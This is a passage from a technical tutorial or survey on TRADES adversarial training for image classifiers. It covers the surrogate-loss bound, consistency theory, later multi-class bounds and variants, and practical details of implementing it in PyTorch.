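$$\Pr[X \text{ near the boundary}] = \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(X')f(X)/\lambda \le 0\}.$$

This step loses nothing, because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign. The final step replaces the indicator with $\phi$, which is valid if $\phi$ is at least 1 at zero and at all negative values. The theorem states the condition only at zero, but that is enough for any decreasing loss, including all four in the table. The condition at zero is also why the logistic loss uses a base-2 logarithm. With a natural logarithm, the loss at zero would be 0.69, and an input just across the boundary would add less than 1 to the bound.

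The looseness introduced by the final step depends on $\lambda$. With the hinge loss, suppose an attacker can lower an input's score from 0.5 only to 0.4. The attacker cannot change the prediction, but the regulariser is still 0.8 when $\lambda = 1$. It falls to 0 when $\lambda = 0.1$. For an input whose score an attacker can move from 2 to $-1$, the true loss is 1, and the regulariser rises from 3 to 21 when $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.1. A small $\lambda$ therefore suits a classifier with few inputs near its boundary.

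### What "tightest" means

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible one that holds uniformly over all distributions and predictors. The support for this is their Theorem 3.2, which adds the assumption that $\phi(\alpha)$ tends to zero as $\alpha$ grows. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any $\xi > 0$, there exist a distribution, a function $f$ and a $\lambda$ such that $R_{rob}(f) - R^*_{nat} = \theta$ and

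$$\psi(\theta - \rho) \le R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi \le \psi(\theta - \rho) + \xi,$$

where $\rho$ is the value of the regulariser. The left inequality restates the upper bound. The right one says that in this example the upper bound is almost an equality.

In the proof's example, all the data lie on two points where $+1$ is the more likely label, and $f$ is negative everywhere. This classifier disagrees with the Bayes decision at both points. It has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all of its robust error is natural error. Since $f(X)f(X')$ is always positive, the regulariser also vanishes as $\lambda$ shrinks.

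Suppose both points have $\eta = 0.8$, $f = -0.01$ everywhere, and the loss is the hinge loss. The natural error is 0.8 and the Bayes classifier's is 0.2, so the left side of Theorem 3.1 is 0.6. The surrogate risk is 1.006, and its minimum is 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the regulariser is zero and the bound is 0.606, very close to the true value of 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the regulariser is 0.9999 and the bound is about 1.606.

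Theorem 3.2 shows that no smaller function can replace $\psi^{-1}$, a result about ordinary classification. The example has no boundary error, so the theorem does not show how well the regulariser measures it. The theorem also does not limit the slack for a particular network on a particular dataset.

### A check on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues measured that slack once, when classifying handwritten digits as 1 or 3. They trained a small convolutional network with the hinge loss, for which $\psi^{-1}$ is the identity, at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. An ordinarily trained network reached zero error and zero loss on the test images, so they set both $R^*_{nat}$ and $R^*_\phi$ to zero. They generated the perturbed images with a 20-step PGD attack. They report robust accuracy, surrogate risk and the gap between the two sides of the theorem. The other columns below are calculated from those figures.

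| $\lambda$ | Robust error | Surrogate risk | Regulariser | Bound | Bound divided by robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0007 | 0.0117 | 0.0124 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0004 | 0.0114 | 0.0118 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0004 | 0.0127 | 0.0131 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0003 | 0.0121 | 0.0125 | 1.9 |

The gaps, which Zhang and colleagues call very small, are below 0.7 percentage points only because the task is so easy that every quantity in the table is small. The bound is still about twice the robust error. The same ratio on CIFAR-10, where the beta 6 network had a robust error of 43%, would give a bound of 87%, nearly useless as a guarantee.

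Every input near the boundary is a robust error, so at $\lambda = 2$ at most 0.57% of inputs are near it, while the regulariser is 1.17%. Replacing the indicator with $\phi$ therefore accounts for at least 0.60 of the 0.67 points of slack. Double counting contributes almost nothing because the network makes almost no natural errors, but it could contribute more on a harder dataset.

### From the theorem to the algorithm

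The theorem suggests minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\},$$

and this objective already departs from the bound, because $\psi^{-1}$ is missing. Zhang and colleagues omit it for simplicity and rely on $\lambda$ to make up for it roughly. For the hinge loss nothing is missing. For the logistic loss, $\psi^{-1}$ behaves like a square root near zero. It turns an excess risk of 0.01 into 0.118, a factor of 12, and an excess risk of 0.0001 into 0.0118, a factor of 118. No fixed weight can imitate that over a whole training run.

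The multi-class training loss also moves $\lambda$ from inside $\phi$ to the outside, where $1/\lambda$ (beta) multiplies the whole regulariser. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the weaknesses of the analysis. Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound when it is inside $\phi$, but with beta as a multiplier, the two-class argument needs beta to be at least 1, since otherwise an input that a perturbation can move across the boundary can add less than 1 to the loss.

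Zhang and colleagues call their extension from two classes to many a heuristic. They replace $\phi$ with cross-entropy, which is calibrated for predicting labels in the multi-class case. But the regulariser compares two predictions, and the usual implementation with a KL divergence breaks the bound. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.51, 0.49) and the perturbed one is (0.49, 0.51). The predicted class has changed, so the 0-1 loss is 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. Beta would have to be about 1,250 to bring the KL term up to 1. The paper writes the regulariser as a cross-entropy, which for these two predictions is 0.694 in natural units, or just over one bit. The KL divergence is this cross-entropy minus the entropy of the clean prediction, and subtracting that entropy removes the lower bound that the proof needs.

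The inner maximum also needs numerical approximation in practice, as Bao and colleagues remark. The theorem uses the worst perturbation in the budget, whereas training uses whatever PGD finds, so the computed regulariser can be too low even with two classes. The theorem also concerns averages over the true distribution, and Zhang and colleagues leave its extension to a finite training set for later work.

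Because of these gaps, a low TRADES loss does not guarantee a low robust error. The theorem motivates the form of the loss, which has one term for accuracy on clean images and another, which uses no labels, for stability. But evidence for the multi-class method has to come from experiments.

### Whether minimising a surrogate minimises robust error

Even without these gaps, a trainer could not use Theorem 3.1 to determine how close $f$ is to the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach. The theorem compares the robust error of $f$ with $R^*_{nat}$, the natural error of the Bayes classifier, which may be far below that minimum. On the striped line, $R^*_{nat}$ is zero but no classifier has a robust error below 1/2, so the bound is at least 1/2 even for the best classifier.

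A surrogate is consistent for robust error if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum always does the same to the robust error. In ordinary binary classification, calibration is equivalent to consistency when the classifier may be any function, as *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) recounts. The equivalence fails under attack because the score at one point affects the worst-case loss of every input an attacker could move there, so a trainer can't choose the best score for each input separately.

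Most of the theory concerns the loss used in PGD training, the maximum of $\phi(f(X')Y)$ over the budget. Its main result, proved by Bao and colleagues, is that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error with linear classifiers. At an input with $\eta = 1/2$, the expected penalty $\tfrac12(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha))$ for a convex $\phi$ is lowest at a score of zero, which is on the decision boundary. But an attacker succeeds there whichever label is drawn, whereas a score far from zero would be wrong only half the time.

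The proposed remedy is a bounded, non-convex loss shifted to the right, so that it penalises scores close to the boundary. In one example, 10.4% of inputs lay close enough to the boundary to be pushed across it under a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss, which levels off at both ends. Convex losses can still be calibrated if $\eta$ stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2 for all inputs, which is a reasonable assumption for clear photographs but not for ambiguous ones.

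Calibration does not imply consistency, as *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) showed with a counterexample. Bao and colleagues had originally stated that it does, and they published a corrected version in which their main results still hold. The 2021 paper concludes that many surrogates in common use have no guarantee. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result beyond linear classifiers by showing that no convex surrogate is consistent under attack.

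A small example shows how the failure happens. Suppose every label is a fair coin toss and all inputs lie within the budget of one another. A constant classifier has a robust error of 1/2, the lowest possible. A classifier whose score is $0.01$ on half of the inputs and $-0.01$ on the rest has a robust error of 1, because an attacker can always reach the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case hinge loss is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1 for any classifier. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss arbitrarily close to this minimum, while the robust error stays at 1.

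*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) characterised all the losses that avoid such failures for every distribution. The condition, as stated in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), is that the lowest value of $C_{1/2}(\alpha)$ must be strictly below $\phi(0)$. This means that when an input is equally likely to have either label, some score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. All four losses in Zhang and colleagues' table fail this condition. The sigmoid loss fails even though it is not convex, because its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ always average to 1, which is also its value at zero. The $\rho$-margin loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at zero to 0 at $\rho$ and is flat on either side, passes because a score of $\rho$ has an average loss of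 only 1/2.

These failures may be rare in practice. The 2024 paper points out that the earlier counterexamples rest on a single, atypical distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) reports that, for data with a probability density, a surrogate is consistent if the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique. The coin-toss example violates this condition, since "always $+1$" and "always $-1$" are equally good. The 2025 paper also studies how quickly robust error falls as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, which the earlier results left open.

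### Consistency of the TRADES loss

The TRADES loss differs from the loss in these theorems, and its two-class form handles the coin-toss example better. With the hinge loss and $\lambda = 1$, a constant score of 1 gives a clean term of 1 and a regulariser of 0. For any classifier that changes sign, both terms are at least 1. The loss is therefore minimised by a classifier that never changes its answer, which is the right solution. With the logistic loss this remains true for $\lambda$ below 4. Above that value the regulariser is too weak, and scores that stay near zero but change sign again approach the lowest loss.

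Awasthi and colleagues found cases in which TRADES fails. They study H-consistency, which is consistency within a restricted family of classifiers, for linear classifiers $w \cdot x$ whose weight vector has length 1, under l2 perturbations. They construct a distribution on which one such classifier has zero robust error, but a different classifier minimises the TRADES loss for every $\lambda > 0$. A second construction gives the same result when no linear classifier is perfect. Both results hold whether $\lambda$ is inside or outside the loss.

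The construction with a perfect classifier depends on the fixed length of the weights. If the family also contains every multiple of its members, as the family of neural networks with unbounded weights does, scaling up the scores of a perfectly robust classifier brings both terms of the two-class TRADES loss towards zero. Each term bounds its part of the robust error, so the robust error of any classifier approaches zero as its loss does. The construction is therefore a counterexample for constrained linear models but weak evidence about deep networks.

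Consistency would in any case describe only the limit as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes that it does not guarantee that a classifier with lower surrogate risk than another also has lower error. Anyone comparing the robustness of two saved networks therefore needs to attack both, even if their TRADES losses differ clearly.

Awasthi and colleagues propose a replacement, the smooth adversarial loss. They write the worst-case loss as the clean loss plus the increase that an attacker can cause. If the slope of $\Phi$ never exceeds $\nu$ in size, this increase is at most $\nu$ times the drop in the score, which gives

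$$\Phi\big(y f(x)\big) + \nu\,\Big|\,y f(x) - \min_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} y f(x')\,\Big|.$$

As in TRADES, one term measures clean accuracy and the other compares clean and perturbed outputs. For multi-class problems, the second term uses the l2 distance between two vectors, one for the clean input and one for the perturbed input, each containing the score differences between the true class and every other class.

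Their guarantee covers many families of classifiers, including neural networks under mild conditions. But it compares a classifier's smooth loss with the lowest value of a different, non-convex margin loss. If the smooth loss cannot reach that value, the bound stays above zero even when the smooth loss is minimised. The guarantee is strongest when some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. Awasthi and colleagues argue that this is realistic because networks can reach 100% robust accuracy when trained on the training and test images together.

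### Bounds for more than two classes

Later results repair parts of Theorem 3.1 for many classes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, supply the part about natural error. When the classifier may be any function, their bound for cross-entropy in natural units is

$$R_{nat}(f) - R^*_{nat} \le \sqrt{2\,\big(R_{CE}(f) - R^*_{CE}\big)},$$

where $R_{CE}$ is the average cross-entropy. Since the identity also holds for many classes, adding the boundary error to both sides gives a multi-class version of the first half of the theorem. Mao and colleagues prove that the form of their bound cannot be improved, but it is demanding. To guarantee a natural error within one point of the minimum, the cross-entropy has to be within 0.00005 of its own minimum. For a restricted family of classifiers, the bound also contains correction terms that depend on the family.

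Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, address the boundary error. Write $F(x)$ for the predicted class and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the network gives to class $y$. Let $z(x)$ be an allowed perturbation that changes the prediction, if one exists. Their bound is

$$R_{rob} \le \Pr[F(X) \ne Y] + \Pr\big[F(X) \ne F(z(X)) \text{ and } p(Y \mid z(X)) < \tfrac12\big].$$

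This follows because an input that contributes to boundary error is classified correctly at $X$ and differently at $z(X)$, so it is misclassified at $z(X)$. A class the network does not predict has a probability below 1/2, ties aside, so the input satisfies both conditions in the last term.

The extra condition removes most of the double counting in Zhang and colleagues' proof. With two classes, a misclassified input near the boundary moves to the correct class at $z(X)$, where $p(Y \mid z(X))$ exceeds 1/2, so the last term does not count it. The bound then equals the robust error. With more classes, some double counting remains, for example when a perturbation changes the prediction for an image of a cat from "dog" to "deer".

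Yang and colleagues also derive a bound in which the weight on a changed prediction is $2p(Y \mid X)$, taken at the clean input. The proof assumes a correctly predicted class has probability above 1/2, which can fail with three or more classes. Suppose every image has probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with the right class first, and an attacker can always change the prediction. The robust error is then 1, but the bound is 0.8.

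Their training method, ARoW (Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization), builds on the valid bound. It multiplies the KL term of TRADES by $2(1 - p(y \mid x'))$, where $x'$ is the perturbed image, so images that the attack damages most receive the most regularisation. It also uses label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty in the true class. The weight is an upper bound on its indicator, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence is not, so the ARoW loss does not bound robust error either. They kept the KL divergence to stay close to TRADES.

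The table compares both modified losses with TRADES at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the numbers after it give the network's depth and width factor. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | TRADES | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% / 55.19% | Smooth: 86.07% / 55.66% |
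| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.86% / 54.31% | ARoW: 87.65% / 55.15% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% / 29.93% | Smooth: 62.25% / 30.63% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.23% / 29.07% | ARoW: 62.38% / 30.42% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% / 57.84% | Smooth: 94.31% / 58.08% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 91.62% / 51.06% | ARoW: 92.79% / 51.93% |

Both losses improve on TRADES in every row, but robust accuracy rises by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. Natural accuracy rises by more in most rows. Yang and colleagues chose each final network by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which tends to inflate the scores of all the methods, including TRADES.

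Label smoothing explains only part of ARoW's advantage. Without it, ARoW still reached 86.83% natural and 55.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.33% and 54.66% for TRADES with label smoothing. Yang and colleagues also grouped the test images by how well a PGD-trained network withstood attacks on them. As the bound suggests, ARoW helped more in the least robust group than in the most robust. The number of images that survived a 10-step PGD attack rose from 317 with TRADES to 357 with ARoW in the least robust group, but only from 3,524 to 3,529 in the most robust. In the worst-performing class, natural accuracy rose from 67.1% to 74.5% and accuracy under the same attack from 27.1% to 31.1%.

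## Running a TRADES training step

With more than two classes, let $f(x)$ stand for the list of softmax probabilities that the network gives to an image $x$. The loss that most TRADES code minimises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The cross-entropy term compares the clean prediction with the label, and the KL term compares it with the prediction for the worst perturbed image $x'$. Each training step first runs an attack to find a strong $x'$ and then updates the weights using both terms.

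### Algorithm 1

Zhang and colleagues call the procedure Algorithm 1. It starts from random or pre-trained weights and repeats four operations until training converges:

1. Read a batch of $m$ labelled images.
2. Copy each image $x_i$ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 to every colour value. This gives the starting point $x'_i$.
3. Move each copy $K$ times in the direction that raises the regulariser, and project it back into the perturbation budget after every move:

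$$x'_i \leftarrow \Pi_{B(x_i,\epsilon)}\Big(x'_i + \eta_1\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x'_i}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x_i), f(x'_i))\big)\Big).$$

4. Update the weights once, using the average gradient of both terms:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta_2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(f(x_i), f(x'_i))\Big].$$

The paper uses cross-entropy for $\mathcal{L}$, while the released code uses the KL divergence in the second term. For CIFAR-10, the 2019 settings were a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.031, an attack step $\eta_1$ of 0.007, $K=10$ steps, batches of 128, a learning rate $\eta_2$ of 0.1 and 100 epochs (passes through the training set). At 0.007 per step, the attack can move a colour value from its original level to the edge of the budget in five steps and from one edge to the other in nine, so ten steps are enough for it to reverse direction.

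After each projection, implementations also clip the values to between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image. A value of 0.98, for example, can rise by only 0.02. Torchattacks, a library that includes the TRADES attack under the name TPGD, projects and clips at every step.

The weight update treats $x'_i$ as a fixed image, so the gradient passes through the network's prediction at $x'_i$ but not through the ten attack steps that produced $x'_i$.

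### Why the attack starts beside the image

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $x'=x$. The clean image is therefore a global minimum of the function that the attack tries to maximise. The gradient there is also zero, as the formula shows:

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) = J(x')^\top\big(f(x') - f(x)\big),$$

where $J(x')$ contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the image. An attack that started exactly at $x$ would take ten steps of size zero. The KL term would stay at zero, and TRADES would turn into ordinary training.

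A tiny offset is enough to prevent this. For a small displacement $\delta$, the divergence is close to $\tfrac12\delta^\top M\delta$, where $M$ is its matrix of second derivatives at $x$, so the gradient is close to $M\delta$. Halving the offset halves the gradient without changing its signs. The attack uses only the signs, so the first step moves almost every value by the full 0.007, even though the noise is typically about a quarter of one level in an 8-bit image.

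The attack in PGD training does not have this problem, because its gradient is normally nonzero at the clean image. The gradient is $J(x')^\top(f(x') - y)$, where $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and the network rarely gives the true class a probability of exactly one.

### One image in numbers

Suppose there are three classes, with the true one listed first. The clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the attack finds a perturbed image with the prediction (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The classifier is right on the clean image and wrong on the perturbed one, so the image counts as a boundary error.

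| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | $-\ln 0.7$ | 0.357 |
| KL, clean to perturbed | $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}$ | 0.208 |
| TRADES loss at beta 6 | $0.357 + 6 \times 0.2085$ | 1.608 |
| Cross-entropy on the perturbed image (PGD training) | $-\ln 0.4$ | 0.916 |
| KL, perturbed to clean | $0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}$ | 0.234 |

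The totals for TRADES and PGD training are on different scales, so we learn little from comparing 1.608 with 0.916. The gradients are more informative, and the next table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to the class scores before the softmax. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the scores with negative entries.

| Source of the gradient | True class | Second class | Third class |
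|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, perturbed image | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| TRADES, perturbed image | −1.80 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| TRADES, clean image, cross-entropy | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| TRADES, clean image, KL term | 1.47 | −1.35 | −0.13 |

On the perturbed image, both methods push the true class up and the second class down. TRADES leaves the third class alone because its probability is already the same in both predictions.

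The two terms of the TRADES loss conflict on the clean image. The KL term can shrink if the perturbed prediction moves towards the clean one, or if the clean prediction moves towards the perturbed one. The second effect pushes the true class's clean score down, while the cross-entropy pushes it up. In this example the two balance at a beta of about 1.2, and at beta 6 the net push is downwards. In a real network the same weights produce both predictions, so the scores do not move independently, but the calculation shows how a large beta can reduce confidence on clean images.

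### Cross-entropy in the paper, KL in the code

The cross-entropy and divergence versions of the regulariser differ by the entropy of the clean prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. For the image above, the cross-entropy of 1.010 is the sum of an entropy of 0.802 and a divergence of 0.208. The choice of version doesn't affect the attack, because the clean prediction stays fixed while $x'$ moves. The entropy is therefore constant, and both versions have the same gradient with respect to $x'$.

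The choice does affect the weight update, because the entropy depends on the weights. The cross-entropy version penalises an uncertain clean prediction even when the attack doesn't change it. With $x'=x$, the regulariser would still be 0.802, which adds 4.8 to the loss at beta 6. The KL version would add nothing, so it doesn't penalise an uncertain prediction as long as the network gives nearby images the same probabilities.

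The direction of the divergence also matters in the code. *Friendly Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) includes a copy of the loss, credited to the TRADES repository. It calls PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* with the logarithm of the perturbed prediction as the first argument and the clean prediction as the second. PyTorch treats the second argument as the target, so the result is $\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))$, as in the formula at the start of this section. This order is easy to misread because it reverses the mathematical notation. Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow swapping the two predictions, but doing so gives a different loss (0.234 instead of 0.208 in the example).

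In the copied loss, the gradient flows through both predictions. Some programmers expect the clean prediction to be a fixed target and "detach" it, so that no gradient passes through it. This removes the last row of the gradient table, so only the cross-entropy contributes a gradient to the clean scores. The printed value of the loss is the same, but the training method is different. Detaching the clean prediction inside the attack is harmless, and Torchattacks does so.

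### An attack that ignores the label

The TRADES attack searches for an image $x'$ on which the network's prediction differs most from its prediction on the clean image $x$. It doesn't use the label, whereas the attack in PGD training searches for an image on which the network gives the true class a low probability. When the network classifies $x$ correctly and is nearly certain, the two objectives are almost the same, because $\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))$ is then close to the cross-entropy at $x'$.

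They diverge on misclassified images. Suppose that the clean prediction is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), with the true class again first, and that the attack can reach either of two perturbed images:

| Prediction on the perturbed image | KL from the clean prediction | Cross-entropy with the label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), now right | 0.626 | 0.357 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), more firmly wrong | 0.045 | 2.303 |

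The TRADES attack selects the first image, which the network classifies correctly, and the weight update then pulls that prediction towards the wrong prediction on the clean image. PGD selects the second image and trains the network to classify it correctly. This is an instance of the double counting in the proof of Theorem 3.1. It matters most early in training and on hard datasets, where many clean predictions are wrong.

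Ignoring the label also makes the optimisation more stable. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* trained networks on images with random labels and found that TRADES converged, while PGD training had unstable gradients. With random labels, PGD training has to fit an arbitrary class across a whole box around each image, whereas the KL term only penalises predictions in the box that differ from the prediction on the original image.

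Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method, also penalises the difference between clean and perturbed outputs, but its attack uses the label, its loss can include cross-entropy on the perturbed images, and it measures the difference with an l2 distance. In the README of the official TRADES repository, Zhang, Yu and colleagues warn users against that distance because their theory requires a classification-calibrated loss in the second term.

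### Batch normalisation and weight decay

Algorithm 1 leaves out several choices that affect the result, including how to handle batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal values to a standard mean and variance. In training mode, the layer uses the current batch's statistics and updates a running average of them. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored average without updating it. The TRADES code switches to evaluation mode for the attack and back to training mode for the weight update.

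Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, recommend keeping the network in evaluation mode while the attack runs. In training mode, every intermediate attack step updates the batch-normalization averages that the network uses at test time, so they mix statistics from images at all stages of the attack. In their PGD training runs with six architectures, evaluation mode gave 0.9 to 1.9 points higher natural accuracy than training mode and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

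A second choice is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The TRADES code uses 0.0002. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10 network and varied both choices, at a budget of 0.031:

| Weight decay | Batch normalisation during the attack | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Training mode | 83.86% | 51.52% |
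| 0.0002 | Evaluation mode (as released) | 85.17% | 51.85% |
| 0.0005 | Training mode | 84.17% | 53.51% |
| 0.0005 | Evaluation mode | 85.34% | 54.64% |

The higher weight decay added 2.0 to 2.8 points of robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues put the gain at about 4 points, which is closer to their result for a wider network, where robust accuracy rose from 50.59% to 54.39%. Evaluation mode added more than a point of natural accuracy in both pairs of rows. Its effect on robust accuracy is less certain, because the 1.1-point gain in the lower pair disappeared when Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 8/255.

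Weight decay gives a larger gain than either modified loss in the previous section gave over TRADES on any dataset. A comparison between two losses is therefore hard to interpret unless both runs used the same weight decay.

### Settings then and now

The paper and the code also differ on the training schedule. The paper gives 100 epochs, but according to Pang and colleagues, the code cuts the learning rate after epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. Stopping then guards against robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in training, so training for all 100 epochs may produce a less robust network than the published one.

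| Setting for CIFAR-10 | TRADES, 2019 | Pang and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 0.031 | 0.031 and 8/255 |
| Attack | 10 steps of 0.007 | 10 steps of 2/255 (0.0078) |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut at epoch 75 | 0.1, cut at epochs 100 and 105 |
| Length of training | 76 epochs (100 in the paper) | 110 epochs |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

Recent work keeps the budget and uses the higher weight decay. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) includes TRADES among its multi-step baselines, with a default budget of 8/255 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005. The networks are often smaller than in 2019. For example, *TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) runs TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and tests it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

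Kozyra and Reinert's results also show that data augmentation belongs on the list of settings. The usual CIFAR-10 augmentation randomly shifts each training image by a few pixels and flips half of the images left to right. When they added their smoothness penalty to TRADES, robust accuracy rose by 7.4 points without augmentation but by only 1.3 points with flips. With the full augmentation pipeline, robust accuracy fell by 8.7 points and natural accuracy by 12.2. An improvement on TRADES measured without augmentation may vanish or reverse in a standard training run.

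### Computing cost

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch. A TRADES step with ten attack steps needs twelve of each, ten for the attack and two for the weight update, because the loss uses both the clean and the perturbed images. PGD training with the same attack needs eleven. This count agrees with Zhang and colleagues' statement that adversarial training is typically more than 10 times slower than ordinary training. The weight update also needs about twice the usual memory for intermediate values. On CIFAR-10, a run of 76 epochs takes about 30,000 weight updates and 300,000 attack steps.

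A TRADES loop in the PyTorch forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1* recomputes the clean prediction at every attack step. In evaluation mode that prediction can't change during the attack, so computing it once, as Torchattacks does, saves nine forward passes per batch.

Another way to save time is to shorten the attack. *Friendly Adversarial Training* stops attacking each image soon after the network misclassifies it. Applied to TRADES with beta 6, this raised natural accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% and lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 56.61% to 55.98%. The PGD result may understate the loss of robustness. When Pang and colleagues tested the same technique in PGD training, accuracy fell by less than a point under a 10-step PGD attack but by about 2 to 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

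Single-step training takes even less compute, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises. Teymourian and colleagues avoid the collapse by adapting the step size to the curvature of the loss. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, their method reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, versus 0.42% for plain FGSM training. They still treat TRADES and PGD training as the upper bound that fast methods try to approach.

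### Common mistakes

The official repository implements the whole step in one function, `trades_loss`, which replaces the cross-entropy line in an ordinary training loop. The user supplies the budget, the step size, the number of steps, beta and the norm (l-infinity or l2). Zhang and colleagues suggest a beta between 1 and 10. Most mistakes come from rewriting the function or passing it the wrong inputs, and several produce no error message.

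The most damaging mistake is probably averaging the KL loss incorrectly. By default, PyTorch averages it over every entry of the output, so it divides by the number of classes as well as the number of images. The TRADES code sums the entries and divides only by the batch size, as PyTorch's `batchmean` option does. With the default, a beta of 6 acts like 0.6 on CIFAR-10, 0.06 on CIFAR-100 and 0.006 on ImageNet. The attack still works because it uses only the signs of the gradient, and natural accuracy looks excellent, so the problem shows up only in a robustness test.

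A related mistake is to pass probabilities as the first argument instead of their logarithms. In the worked example, this gives −1.19 instead of 0.208. A KL divergence is never negative, so a negative value in the training log indicates this mistake.

The function also assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Many training scripts first subtract the dataset's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.031 in those units is about 2/255 in the original ones, so the network trains against perturbations a quarter of the intended size. The clip to the range from 0 to 1 also damages the images, because about half of the standardised values are negative. Making standardisation the network's first layer solves both problems.

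The remaining mistakes concern the switch from attack to update. If the programmer forgets to return the network to training mode, batch normalisation keeps using stale averages. If the attack computes its gradients with PyTorch's `backward`, it also leaves gradients on the weights, which will enter the update unless the code clears them first. The loop in the forum post has a more benign fault. The loop ran on PyTorch 1.0 but stops with an error on 1.3, probably because it never marks the perturbed image as needing a gradient.

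## What the KL term does and how it has been changed

The KL term makes a network's predictions vary less around each image and also makes them less confident. It lowers natural accuracy, and most proposed changes to the term are meant to recover some of that accuracy while keeping the predictions stable.

### Flatter and less confident predictions

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, compared the internal features that ResNet-18 networks compute for clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. The cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.969 for TRADES and 0.942 for PGD training. Stable features are not enough for robustness, because a simpler loss that directly penalised the difference between the features reached 0.9985 but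 had an accuracy of 46.5% under AutoAttack, two points below TRADES.

Another measure of flatness ranks the two methods the other way round. The KL divergence's matrix of second derivatives at the clean image,

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k \,\nabla_x \log p_k \,(\nabla_x \log p_k)^\top,$$

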